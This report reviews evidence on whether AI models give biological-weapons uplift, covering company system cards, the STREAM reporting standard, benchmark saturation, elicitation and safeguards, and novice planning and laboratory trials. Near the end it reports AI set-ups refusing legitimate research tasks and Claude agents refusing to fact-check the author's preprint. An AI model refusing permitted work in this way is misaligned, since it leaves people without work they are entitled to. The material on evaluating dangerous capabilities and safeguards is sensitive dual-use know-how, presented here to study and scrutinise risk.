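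The burden of proof had therefore moved. In 2024 OpenAI looked for proof that GPT-4 helped, while in 2025 Anthropic looked for proof that Opus 4 did not help too much, and neither found it. Under Anthropic's standard, OpenAI would have struggled to rule out a meaningful gain from GPT-4, especially as it had no agreed figure for what would count as meaningful. The shift from "little uplift" to "cannot rule it out" is partly due to this change of question, but some of it is real, because the ratio rose from 1.53 to 2.53 in three months within a single trial design.

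Ho and Berg think Anthropic was largely right to act, even though they did not find strong evidence in the companies' tests that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. These views are compatible if the burden of extra safeguards is small compared with the harm they might prevent. Anthropic was open about the main weakness in its evidence, which was that it did not know how uplift on a written plan translates into real-world uplift. Its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. It had funded longer studies of laboratory skill, a subject that a trial with novices examined in 2026.

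When a company says "we cannot rule it out", a government has grounds to treat the risk as open and to ask for safeguards while it remains open, but not to announce that AI can now help terrorists build biological weapons. The phrase also gives no probability, so a company could use it whether it was 5 per cent or 60 per cent confident that its model is dangerous.

### OpenAI and Google follow

A few weeks later, in June 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said he expected some successors of the o3 model to reach the High level in biology, Fortune (2025) reported. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, the company wrote that it was not acceptable to "wait and see" whether an attack happened before deciding on safeguards.

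The first product OpenAI treated as High was ChatGPT agent, in July. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes it as a system that can browse websites, carry out multi-step research and run code. OpenAI had withheld tools like these from GPT-4 in its 2024 study, and had warned then that they could make a model considerably more useful to an attacker. NTI takes the High rating to mean that OpenAI saw a risk of meaningful help to novices, which is close to what Anthropic had decided about Opus 4. Both companies decided to add protection under uncertainty, without having observed a novice succeeding.

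Google's early warning in the California Report concerned cyberattacks, but by late summer 2025 Google DeepMind and xAI had also said that their most powerful models might have dangerous capabilities in biology. Four companies with different models had then reached similar conclusions within a few months. This makes it less likely that one faulty test was responsible, although the companies share some benchmarks and so could share some mistakes. Google gave outsiders less information. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, a review of a rival's system card, Mowshowitz complained that Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro mentioned many safety tests without giving the results.

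### The tests run out

Many of the companies' biosecurity tests had become saturated, meaning that models did so well on them that a higher score no longer helped anyone judge the danger. Ho and Berg found that two of the three public biology benchmarks companies used most often were largely saturated by June 2025. The exception was SecureBio's virology test, which asks about practical laboratory problems.

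Anthropic, however, had already called the same test saturated. Both can be right because they used "saturated" in different senses. The test could still rank models, since they were all far from a perfect score, but they had all outscored the human experts, so their results no longer gave grounds for reassurance. Similarly, GPT-6.2 Astra scored nearly three times the experts' average but well below a perfect score.

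Ho and Berg estimated that benchmarks made up around 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological tests, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's, so the limits of benchmarks affect much of the companies' evidence. A low benchmark score is good evidence that a model is safe, but a high score is ambiguous because the model may be able to help an attacker or may only be good at answering test questions.

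The same happened to tests for the more serious danger, help with new weapons. SecureBio wrote a set of "creative biology" questions about engineering harmless organisms, on which its researchers expected human experts to score about 10 per cent. Claude Opus 4 averaged 45 per cent, and scored 81 per cent when Anthropic counted the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic preferred the average, reasoning that an attacker could not tell which answer was correct. Earlier models had scored about the same, but Anthropic did not treat that as strong evidence of safety. It warned that a series of small steps could cross an important threshold unnoticed.

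OpenAI has responded by writing harder tests. It already rates its GPT-6.2 models High in biology, so it now needs to determine whether a model has reached Critical. Turner quotes the system card's description of one test, in which the model must predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly, so the model could not have seen the answers in training. Another test requires the model to invent new methods for computational biology and scores their accuracy and originality separately.

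These tests are closer to what a scientist does, and much harder to pass from memory. But with only 21 results, a model that predicted 15 correctly could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 50 to 86 per cent, so it might be excellent or no better than a coin flip. OpenAI labels both tests exploratory.

### What the 2026 judgements rest on

Anthropic also changed its approach. It now calls its thresholds for known and novel weapons CB-1 and CB-2, respectively. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model it assessed under the policy it adopted in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of that model's system card, Anthropic put less weight on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. The model had saturated many of the concrete tests, so the conclusion that it had probably crossed CB-1 involved more judgement.

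Since then the argument has been about CB-2. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 put the model below that level but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. Anthropic added that it believes Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This is a stronger claim than "we cannot rule it out" because it asserts a danger, but it is the company's opinion and not the result of a controlled trial.

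Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives two reasons for keeping that model below CB-2. The model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier. It also had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, and these limited how far it could replace scarce human experts. The weaknesses are the better reason, because a comparison with the previous model is reassuring only if the judgement about that model was right, and Anthropic had warned against this kind of reassurance in 2025.

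The evidence for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, came partly from teams of experts who used it on demanding research tasks, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another involving rare-earth elements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main findings from the system card. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage task, and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth task, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5.

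These figures suggest that the model saved a lot of time. But they are participants' opinions about what would have happened without it, which are weaker evidence than a control group's results. Participants who had just relied on an assistant for two working days may not be good judges of how they would have managed alone.

Anthropic was reassured by the low quality of the work. No report produced with this model or an earlier one had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which technical details mattered. An expert could perhaps supply that judgement, which is why the company tests teams of experts as well as the model.

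Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2, but he doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. He also complained that Anthropic had not said what higher number would have changed its conclusion. That complaint seems fair. In 2025 outsiders could compare 2.53 with 2.8 and argue about the margin. Anthropic published no such comparison figure for the feasibility score of 3, so outsiders can't tell whether a 4 would have alarmed the company or whether it would have waited for a 7.

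A government can take the current ratings, CB-1 at Anthropic and High at OpenAI, as admissions that the companies now rely on safeguards rather than on their models being too weak to help a novice. Anthropic offers the same underlying model in two forms, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong biological safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical research must apply for Mythos. "Below CB-2" is a much weaker assurance than it sounds, because Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below that level in the same document in which it judged that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help a well-resourced attacker.

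## What can outsiders not check in a published result?

Readers of a system card see a test score and the company's conclusion about it, but little of how the company got from one to the other. This is an information asymmetry, because the developer knows much more than the people who have to judge the result. Since 2025, several groups have reviewed companies' system cards and recorded what was missing.

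### A checklist for system cards

The most detailed check uses STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues. The three lead authors separately expanded an older checklist by their colleague Luca Righetti, then merged their drafts. Twenty-three experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies commented on the merged draft, and five people tested a late version on two real system cards to see whether their scores agreed. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the threat, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, the model's results, the comparison with people, and the company's interpretation. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

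STREAM covers only benchmarks, and it grades how a test is reported rather than how good the test is, so a company could get full marks for reporting a useless test. The information must be in the system card itself, even if an academic paper already gives it. McCaslin and colleagues think that a card missing any criterion doesn't tell outsiders enough to scrutinise the test.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. Two of the researchers independently marked most of the tests against the standard, all three settled the disagreements, and each company had a chance to object. The three researchers had also helped write STREAM. The companies could not have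 followed the standard because it came out after their system cards.

Some criteria are alternatives (for example, a test has either human or automatic graders), which leaves 23 to compare. Together, the three cards met 16 of these at least partly, including eight in full, but no single card came close to those totals on any one test.

| | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
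| Criteria at least partly met | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | 11 of 23 at most | 5 of 19 at most |
| Human expert score on the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Confidence intervals on the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Example question | No | No | No |
| Full details of elicitation | No | No | No |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | No | No | No |

The last three rows are among seven criteria that no card met. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, so the marks, which reflect early 2025, may be too harsh for later cards.

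### Questions, grading and human comparisons

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons but published none of them. Reed and colleagues point out that readers therefore can't tell whether the questions asked for facts or for plans, or how detailed a good answer had to be. This matters because good answers to factual questions would be much less worrying than good plans.

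Outsiders sometimes cannot tell how a result was calculated. Ho and Berg, who reviewed eight developers for the research group Epoch AI, had to guess what Anthropic meant by "raw uplift" in its planning trial. They guessed that it was the gain in score divided by the score of the people who had the model. On that definition, Anthropic's two thresholds for significant risk, a raw uplift of 0.8 and a ratio of 5 between scores with and without the model, are equivalent, because 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Anthropic could have removed the ambiguity by publishing a one-line formula. Ho and Berg concluded that they could do little more than take the companies' word, even for those that had shared the most.

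The format of a test can also hide progress. In OpenAI's card, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent on SecureBio's virology test. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. On a harder version that SecureBio later recommended, in which the model must pick every correct statement and no wrong ones, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. Anyone who relied on the card in April 2025 would have missed this nine-point improvement. Nobody acted improperly, because OpenAI had stated which format it used and SecureBio had not yet published its advice.

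In its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of these comparisons favors the model, because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. Even so, a legislator who saw only Google's comparison would get a very different impression of the results than one who also saw the expert scores.

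Even a fully disclosed benchmark would not show outsiders how dangerous a high score is. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), a preprint that brings together hundreds of papers, is mainly about the gap between benchmark scores and real-world risk. SecureBio, which helped create the virology test, calls the link between them an open question.

Results for each question would help a little, because a single average can hide gains concentrated in certain tasks. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. They found that many tasks were no longer informative, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk.

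### Elicitation, versions and safeguards

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives a cybersecurity example of how much weak elicitation can understate a model's abilities. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5 per cent of a set of software flaws. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71 per cent on its first attempt and all of them given several attempts.

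In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) found something similar in Google DeepMind's own results. The company reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. He admits that he cherry-picked his examples, because the companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. Neither example concerns biology, but Meta reports in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) that scores on its chemical and biological tests also varied with the model's standing instructions and its access to tools.

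A score also depends on which version of the model was tested. Companies often test an early snapshot, which may be less capable than the model they release. Removing a model's safeguards can also make it less capable. McCaslin and colleagues cite an OpenAI card in which the version with safeguards scored higher than the one without them on two chemical and biological tests. A score reported without the version could therefore be too high or too low.

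*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should report results from both before and after safeguards are added. It found that OpenAI had done this for o1. Google had reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, and Anthropic had reported results only for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, without defining the term.

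A small study of chemistry questions showed why tests of knowledge and tests of refusals are both necessary. GPT-4o and o1 each answered 70 to 75 per cent of the questions correctly, so a test of knowledge alone would have rated them about equally dangerous. When the researchers rewrote the questions as realistic requests from an attacker, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15 per cent, but it had answered only 45 per cent of the original questions correctly. A test of refusals alone would have rated it about the same as o1, although o1 would be far more useful to someone who got past its safeguards. The models are now old. The researchers also had no versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with questions mild enough for the public versions to answer.

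A test result described as "after safeguards" can mean many things. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Watson and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of models and supporting software. Refusal rates ranged from 1 to 62 per cent on research tasks that concealed a hazard, and from 7 to 74 per cent on legitimate ones. In one assessment of OpenAI models, SecureBio did not systematically try to break the safeguards and wrote that it was uncertain whether they would hold. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models.

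### Missing thresholds and missing tests

OpenAI's "on the cusp" statement of April 2025 implied that its models could not yet give novices meaningful help. On three of OpenAI's four biological tests, o3 matched or clearly beat the experts, and OpenAI said that the fourth was reaching saturation. Stein-Perlman could not find an explanation of why these results indicated safety, or what score would have indicated danger.

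He had the same complaint about Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic placed below its threshold of concern without saying which test results it based that decision on. Anthropic did set thresholds for many of its tests, while Ho and Berg found no clear ones for individual tests at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

Outsiders know least about tests that never reach a system card. Of the eight developers that Ho and Berg reviewed in June 2025, four (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about whether they had run biological tests on their models. Stein-Perlman adds that Meta tested Llama 4 for biological threats without sharing the results, and that Amazon did not share the results of some red teaming of its Nova models. Meta has since published more.

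A company can also stop running a test, or stop relying on it. In February 2025 Anthropic wrote that one set of laboratory questions could no longer show that a model was safe. Stein-Perlman noticed that three months later the company reported Claude 4's results on the same set without repeating the warning. Anthropic handled a later case better in September 2026, when it announced that it would retire its DNA-screening test and explained that the scores might not reflect whether the designs would work.

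Readers may also not know who did the testing. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined evaluation reports and found that most left out the testers' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

### One score from September 2026

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, gives the model a score of 0.58 on SecureBio's virology test, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. The table applies the first five groups of STREAM criteria to this result.

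| STREAM asks for | What Anthropic reports with the result | What a reader can't check there |
|---|---|---|
| Threat and threshold | Relevant to known weapons; "notable" from 0.221 upwards | What a pass should change, since earlier models had also passed |
| Example question | None | What kind of problem the model solved |
| Construction and scoring | Multiple-choice questions, partly with images, from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety | How many questions, and whether the experts took the same format |
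| Version and safeguards | Two statements that conflict | Which version scored 0.58 |
| Elicitation | An update lets newer models use their reasoning settings | Which settings, instructions and tools the model had |
| Model's performance | An average, with 95 per cent intervals on a chart | How many runs |
| Human comparison | The experts' average | How many experts, their qualifications and how long they had |

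Readers could fill some of the gaps from the earlier Anthropic cards that this one cites, or from the paper that introduced the test. That paper explains, for example, that the experts had internet access and answered questions in their own specialities. STREAM gives no credit for details found only in these other documents, but they make the result easier to interpret than the table suggests.

The conflict over versions is harder to resolve. One passage says Anthropic ran every evaluation in the chapter on the final version of Mythos 5.1. Another, two pages later, says the model's refusals lowered its scores on tests about known weapons, so several of the scores come from an earlier version without safeguards. The virology test is one of these tests, but its score isn't labeled with the version that produced it.

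The scoring format is also uncertain, because "multiple-choice" could mean either version of the test. The experts took the harder one. o3 scored about 15 points higher on the easier version, although the questions also differed slightly. Subtracting 15 points from Mythos 5.1's score would leave it at 43 per cent, still nearly twice the experts' average, so the main finding that the model beats experts on questions like these seems to hold.

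Comparisons between models are much less reliable. Anthropic had recently updated the test, and it published scores for two older models on both versions. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new version, Opus 5 dropped to 0.55 and Mythos 5 rose to 0.59, so the order reversed. Anthropic considers these differences too small to matter, which is reasonable, but then the gap of 0.01 between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 is also too small to show that progress has stopped. Readers know about the reversal only because Anthropic published both sets of scores.

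STREAM's sixth group concerns the overall verdict. Anthropic does connect the score to a conclusion, saying that the score, together with other evidence, supports the view that the model may have reached CB-1. It also admits that it is hard to be fully confident about this.

### Would full disclosure be dangerous?

Companies reply that a complete account of their tests would spread dangerous information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this the transparency-security trade-off, in which openness lets outsiders hold a company to account but can also help people who want to cause harm. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, proposes three tiers of disclosure. The public would get a study's main findings, limitations and results on public benchmarks. Trusted networks would also get full threat models and in-depth methods. Private datasets and specific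 weaknesses in a model would stay confidential.

Security is a convincing reason for some omissions. A good answer to a question about weapons or a working method for getting past safeguards could help an attacker, and a detailed account of which stages of an attack the model helps with most might show someone where to start. Companies also have a reason to keep questions private, because later models could learn the answers in training. They could still print one example with the sensitive words blacked out, as OpenAI did in its 2024 study of GPT-4.

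Elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's best performance in a test, is harder to disclose. The exact instructions used might help an attacker do the same, and they may also be commercially valuable. But a company could say how many hours its staff spent, how many attempts the model had and whether it could search the web, without revealing the instructions. An outside body could check the details that the company doesn't publish.

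The reply fails for most of the other gaps, because it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from learning the number of questions, the number of runs, the experts' qualifications or the version of the model. Ho and Berg make the same objection about the planning trial, for which Anthropic did not give the range of possible scores.

The companies' own disclosures suggest that much of the missing information is safe to publish. For most of the STREAM criteria, at least one of the three cards from 2025 gave some of the information, so at least one company had judged it safe to print. OpenAI and Anthropic evidently thought that expert scores on the virology test were safe to publish, even if Google did not. More recently, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gave the limit on the length of each answer, the number of runs (three) and the method for counting refusals in its biological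 tests. These details would be no more dangerous in a report on a stronger model, although Beam's developer may have had less to hide because it rates the model's biological risk as limited.

The danger of publishing doesn't explain the missing thresholds either. A company may prefer to weigh all its evidence together, and Reed and colleagues accept that this can be justified while the science is young. They suggest that the company publish an indicative set of results that would raise the rating, which it could later revise if it explained why. OpenAI already sets such thresholds internally, so it would only have to publish them.

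### Reasons to understate and reasons to overstate

Self-interest might explain any omissions that danger does not. Ho and Berg argue that a company has a reason to underreport a model's biological ability, or to test for it less thoroughly, because a worrying result brings extra safeguards and delay. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These cases show that companies sometimes hide dangers, but they are not evidence that an AI company has done so.

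The evidence about AI companies is weaker. Google reported only on Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards, which made the model look less dangerous than it might have been without them. McCaslin and colleagues also cite press reports that safety teams had only days, or even hours, to consider results before some releases. The known mistakes in elicitation mostly made models look weaker than they were, but such mistakes normally have this effect whatever the motive, so haste would explain the pattern as well as bad faith would.

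Other critics accuse the companies of exaggerating. *Against credulous AI hype* alleges that Anthropic published claims about an unreleased model to build excitement before selling shares to the public. This is an opinion about motive, and the post offers no evidence that any biological result was inflated. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said evaluations of whether models deceive people were "effectively designed to grab headlines". He was not talking about biology tests.

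There is better evidence that companies exaggerate their models' general ability. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* describes how Google's PaLM model looked stronger in its announcement than it proved for most uses, but warns that such exaggeration is not always deliberate. A company can be tempted to make a model look both powerful and safe in the same document. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic advertises that the model leads on most of the life-science benchmarks reported there, and also cites the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement as reasons for a lower danger rating. Both claims can be true, because benchmarks set well-defined problems and weapons development does not. But the company benefits from both, and readers depend on it for most of the evidence.

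A company that exaggerated its models' biological danger would turn away customers with legitimate work, which ordinary boasting would not do. Anthropic restricts what most customers can do in biology because of its ratings, and Wintermute and colleagues found that many set-ups refused legitimate research tasks. When Turner asked a group of Claude agents to fact-check his preprint, nearly every model he tried refused at some point, and he finished the checking by hand.

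Restrictions would hurt a company less if new rules also imposed them on its competitors, so the suspicion that companies use warnings to shape regulation is hard to dismiss. The evidence for it is motive and lobbying, and none of the critics here points to an altered test. Companies also have an innocent reason to err toward overestimating the risk. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), a newsletter by Turner, argues that missing a real biological danger does far more harm than a false alarm. A company could therefore publish the same warning out of caution or to boast.

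One STREAM criterion would restrain both kinds of company. For full marks, a developer must say what evidence would have changed its conclusion, and whether it published those conditions or gave them to a credible outsider before seeing the results. It would then have to explain itself if it raised its threshold after a worrying score or lowered it to make an unremarkable score look dramatic.

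## Do studies done outside the companies agree?

Outside researchers mostly agree with the companies that AI models now answer practical biology questions better than many specialists. They have found much weaker evidence that the models help beginners in a laboratory. In the largest trial, published in February 2026, novices with AI models were no more likely to complete the core work than novices with only the internet.

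### RAND's attack-planning exercise

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes one of the earliest controlled studies, which RAND ran in 2023. In it, 45 researchers played attackers in 15 teams of three. Each team had seven weeks, and each member up to 80 hours, to write a plan for a biological attack in one of four scenarios. The main comparison involved 12 of the teams, three per scenario. One of the three had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two unnamed chatbots. Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

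Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30. If the chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large nearly two times in three. None of the plans was good enough to carry out. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of summer 2023.

That conclusion is a little stronger than the scores support. With groups of only four and eight teams, the 95 per cent range for the chatbots' effect runs from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. A gain of 0.8 would have been more than a fifth of the internet teams' average score. OpenAI's study of GPT-4 found small gains that could have been due to chance, which is broadly compatible with these results.

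Because of its safeguards, one of the two chatbots also refused many detailed questions, so its teams went back to searching the web. The best score, 5.24, went to an extra team skilled at getting around safeguards, but its chat logs showed that it succeeded by carefully reading academic papers. Two extra teams with little experience of biology or chatbots came last and third from last, despite having chatbots. Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating either RAND's findings or OpenAI's as conclusive.

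### Did the evidence justify the attention?

By the end of 2024, a US executive order, the EU's AI Act and two international summits had raised concerns about biological risks from AI. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, asked whether the research justified these concerns. They found four studies of whether chatbots help people plan an attack, one of which did not compare chatbots with the internet. The other three were RAND's, OpenAI's and a test of Claude 3, for which Anthropic reported "minor uplift" but gave few details. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support the popular concern, though they wrote that dismissing the risk would be irresponsible.

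They complained mainly that the studies covered only the information an attacker needs, not the materials, equipment or practical skill. They wanted researchers to examine the whole process, and policymakers to pay more attention to AI models built for biology.

The review was right that the evidence was thin, but it went beyond that evidence when it said that current chatbots did not "meaningfully increase" the risk. Three small studies that find no clear effect cannot rule one out.

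Nine of the paper's 13 authors worked at universities or at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Of the other four, one worked at the AI developer Mistral AI and three, including the first and last authors, worked at Cohere, another developer, or its research arm. Both companies sell models that biosecurity rules might cover, so they stood to gain if lawmakers decided that the concern was premature. However, readers can check the paper's argument against the studies it cites, which they cannot do with a company's unpublished test. Another author, Rishi Bommasani, was later the first-named author of the California Report, which expressed more concern. The two positions are compatible because AI companies had released much stronger models in between.

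Peppin and colleagues thought lawmakers were neglecting AI tools that design or predict biological molecules, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, studied these tools in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report written in response to a presidential order. The report found that the tools were still limited in how accurately they could model the way a pathogen causes disease.

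The National Academies' finding is reassuring about one route to a new weapon as of March 2025. It provides very little evidence on whether a general-purpose chatbot could help a novice make a known one, which was the companies' main concern that spring. A legislator who cites it to rebut a warning from OpenAI or Anthropic is comparing answers to different questions.

### Models against virologists

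A month later, the Virology Capabilities Test, the SecureBio benchmark that appears in many system cards, provided much stronger evidence on chatbots' knowledge. Researchers from SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC worked on it, according to the OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025). Its questions are about why laboratory work has gone wrong, and they exclude explicitly hazardous material. The version described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* has 279 questions, 172 of which require interpreting an image.

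The harder format shows four to ten statements at a time, and any combination of them could be the right answer. Guessing rarely works, because four statements allow 16 possible answers and ten allow 1,024. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 per cent on this format, twice the expert virologists' average.

Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, found a similar pattern in a broader test of 27 models on eight biology benchmarks, each run ten times. On the virology questions without images, the best score rose more than fourfold between November 2022 and April 2025. The companies' claims about what their models know therefore hold up well, and outsiders can check them by running benchmarks on models already on sale.

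Benchmarks test a model without a human user. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models help novices, though only with work done on a computer. The study gave 57 novices questions and design problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Some worked with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while others had only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent range 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

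The multiple sounds more alarming than the scores behind it. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to 17 per cent, so novices with models still got most answers wrong. (Those rounded figures give a ratio closer to 3.4, so the published one probably includes a statistical adjustment.) The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices evidently didn't get full use of the models when asking the questions and choosing among the answers.

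### 153 novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on practical work comes from a trial by Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which involved 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer participants or were much shorter.

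The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless stand-ins and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried out the whole process. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two tested basic liquid handling and measuring genetic material. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. They got a goal, a list of supplies with irrelevant items mixed in, and as many attempts as they wanted. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used the models, and the researchers had registered their main outcome in advance.

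That main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with models managed it, and so did five without.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | about 0.97 to 1.60 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | about 1.02 to 1.60 |
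| Estimate for a typical task | | | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The ranges for growing cells come from applying a standard approximation to the published counts. The last row comes from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues built after seeing that few people had finished. It combines all five tasks and gives a probability of about 85 per cent that AI models help at all with a task like these.

The secondary results mostly favour the models. People who had them succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on every step except the final step of DNA assembly. This suggests that models helped people to start the tasks and get further in them, but did not help many more people to finish.

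These results need some caution. The only significant difference in success rates was among people who attended regularly, and leaving out the others weakens random assignment's protection against bias. The study also tested only whether models helped. Also checking whether they hurt performance (a two-sided test) would roughly double the probability of seeing such a difference by chance, from 0.025 to about 0.05 for the regular attenders. Unlike OpenAI in 2024, Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks.

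The main result, "no significant difference", is also less reassuring than it sounds. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the group with models to finish the core tasks. Because so few finished in either group, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports "some confidence" that there was no large effect. That is fair for a very large effect, but the trial could easily have missed a smaller one that would still worry a government.

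Forecasters had overestimated both how well the novices would do and how much AI would help them. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues cite forecasts of 12 per cent success without models and 27 per cent with them.

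Anthropic's planning trial can be roughly compared with the laboratory study because both included Claude Opus 4. People who wrote plans with the model scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet. In the laboratory study, where participants could also use models from Google and OpenAI, the best estimate was a 1.42-fold increase in success rates. Because the first figure is based on scores for written plans, the size of the difference between the two isn't meaningful. But the difference is consistent with Anthropic's own doubts about how much a written plan shows.

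Participants in the trial started with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last part. By December 2026, even the newest of these models was nearly 16 months old, and later models scored much higher than o3 on the virology test. Hong and colleagues advise against using their results as a worst case.

### Why high scores and weak results can both be true

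Experts write benchmark questions and include the relevant details. A beginner may not know which details matter, or recognise a bad answer. In the Active Site trial, 40 per cent of the people with access to models never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. People with and without access both named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with access came to see the models as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that they were missing out.

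Participants' lack of "tacit knowledge", biologists' term for skill acquired through practice, now seems to explain only part of the weak results. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts for the DNA task. Before any hands-on work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, which a computer should be good at. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as getting this right because their orders included the correct pieces, but the notebooks showed that many then used the wrong ones.

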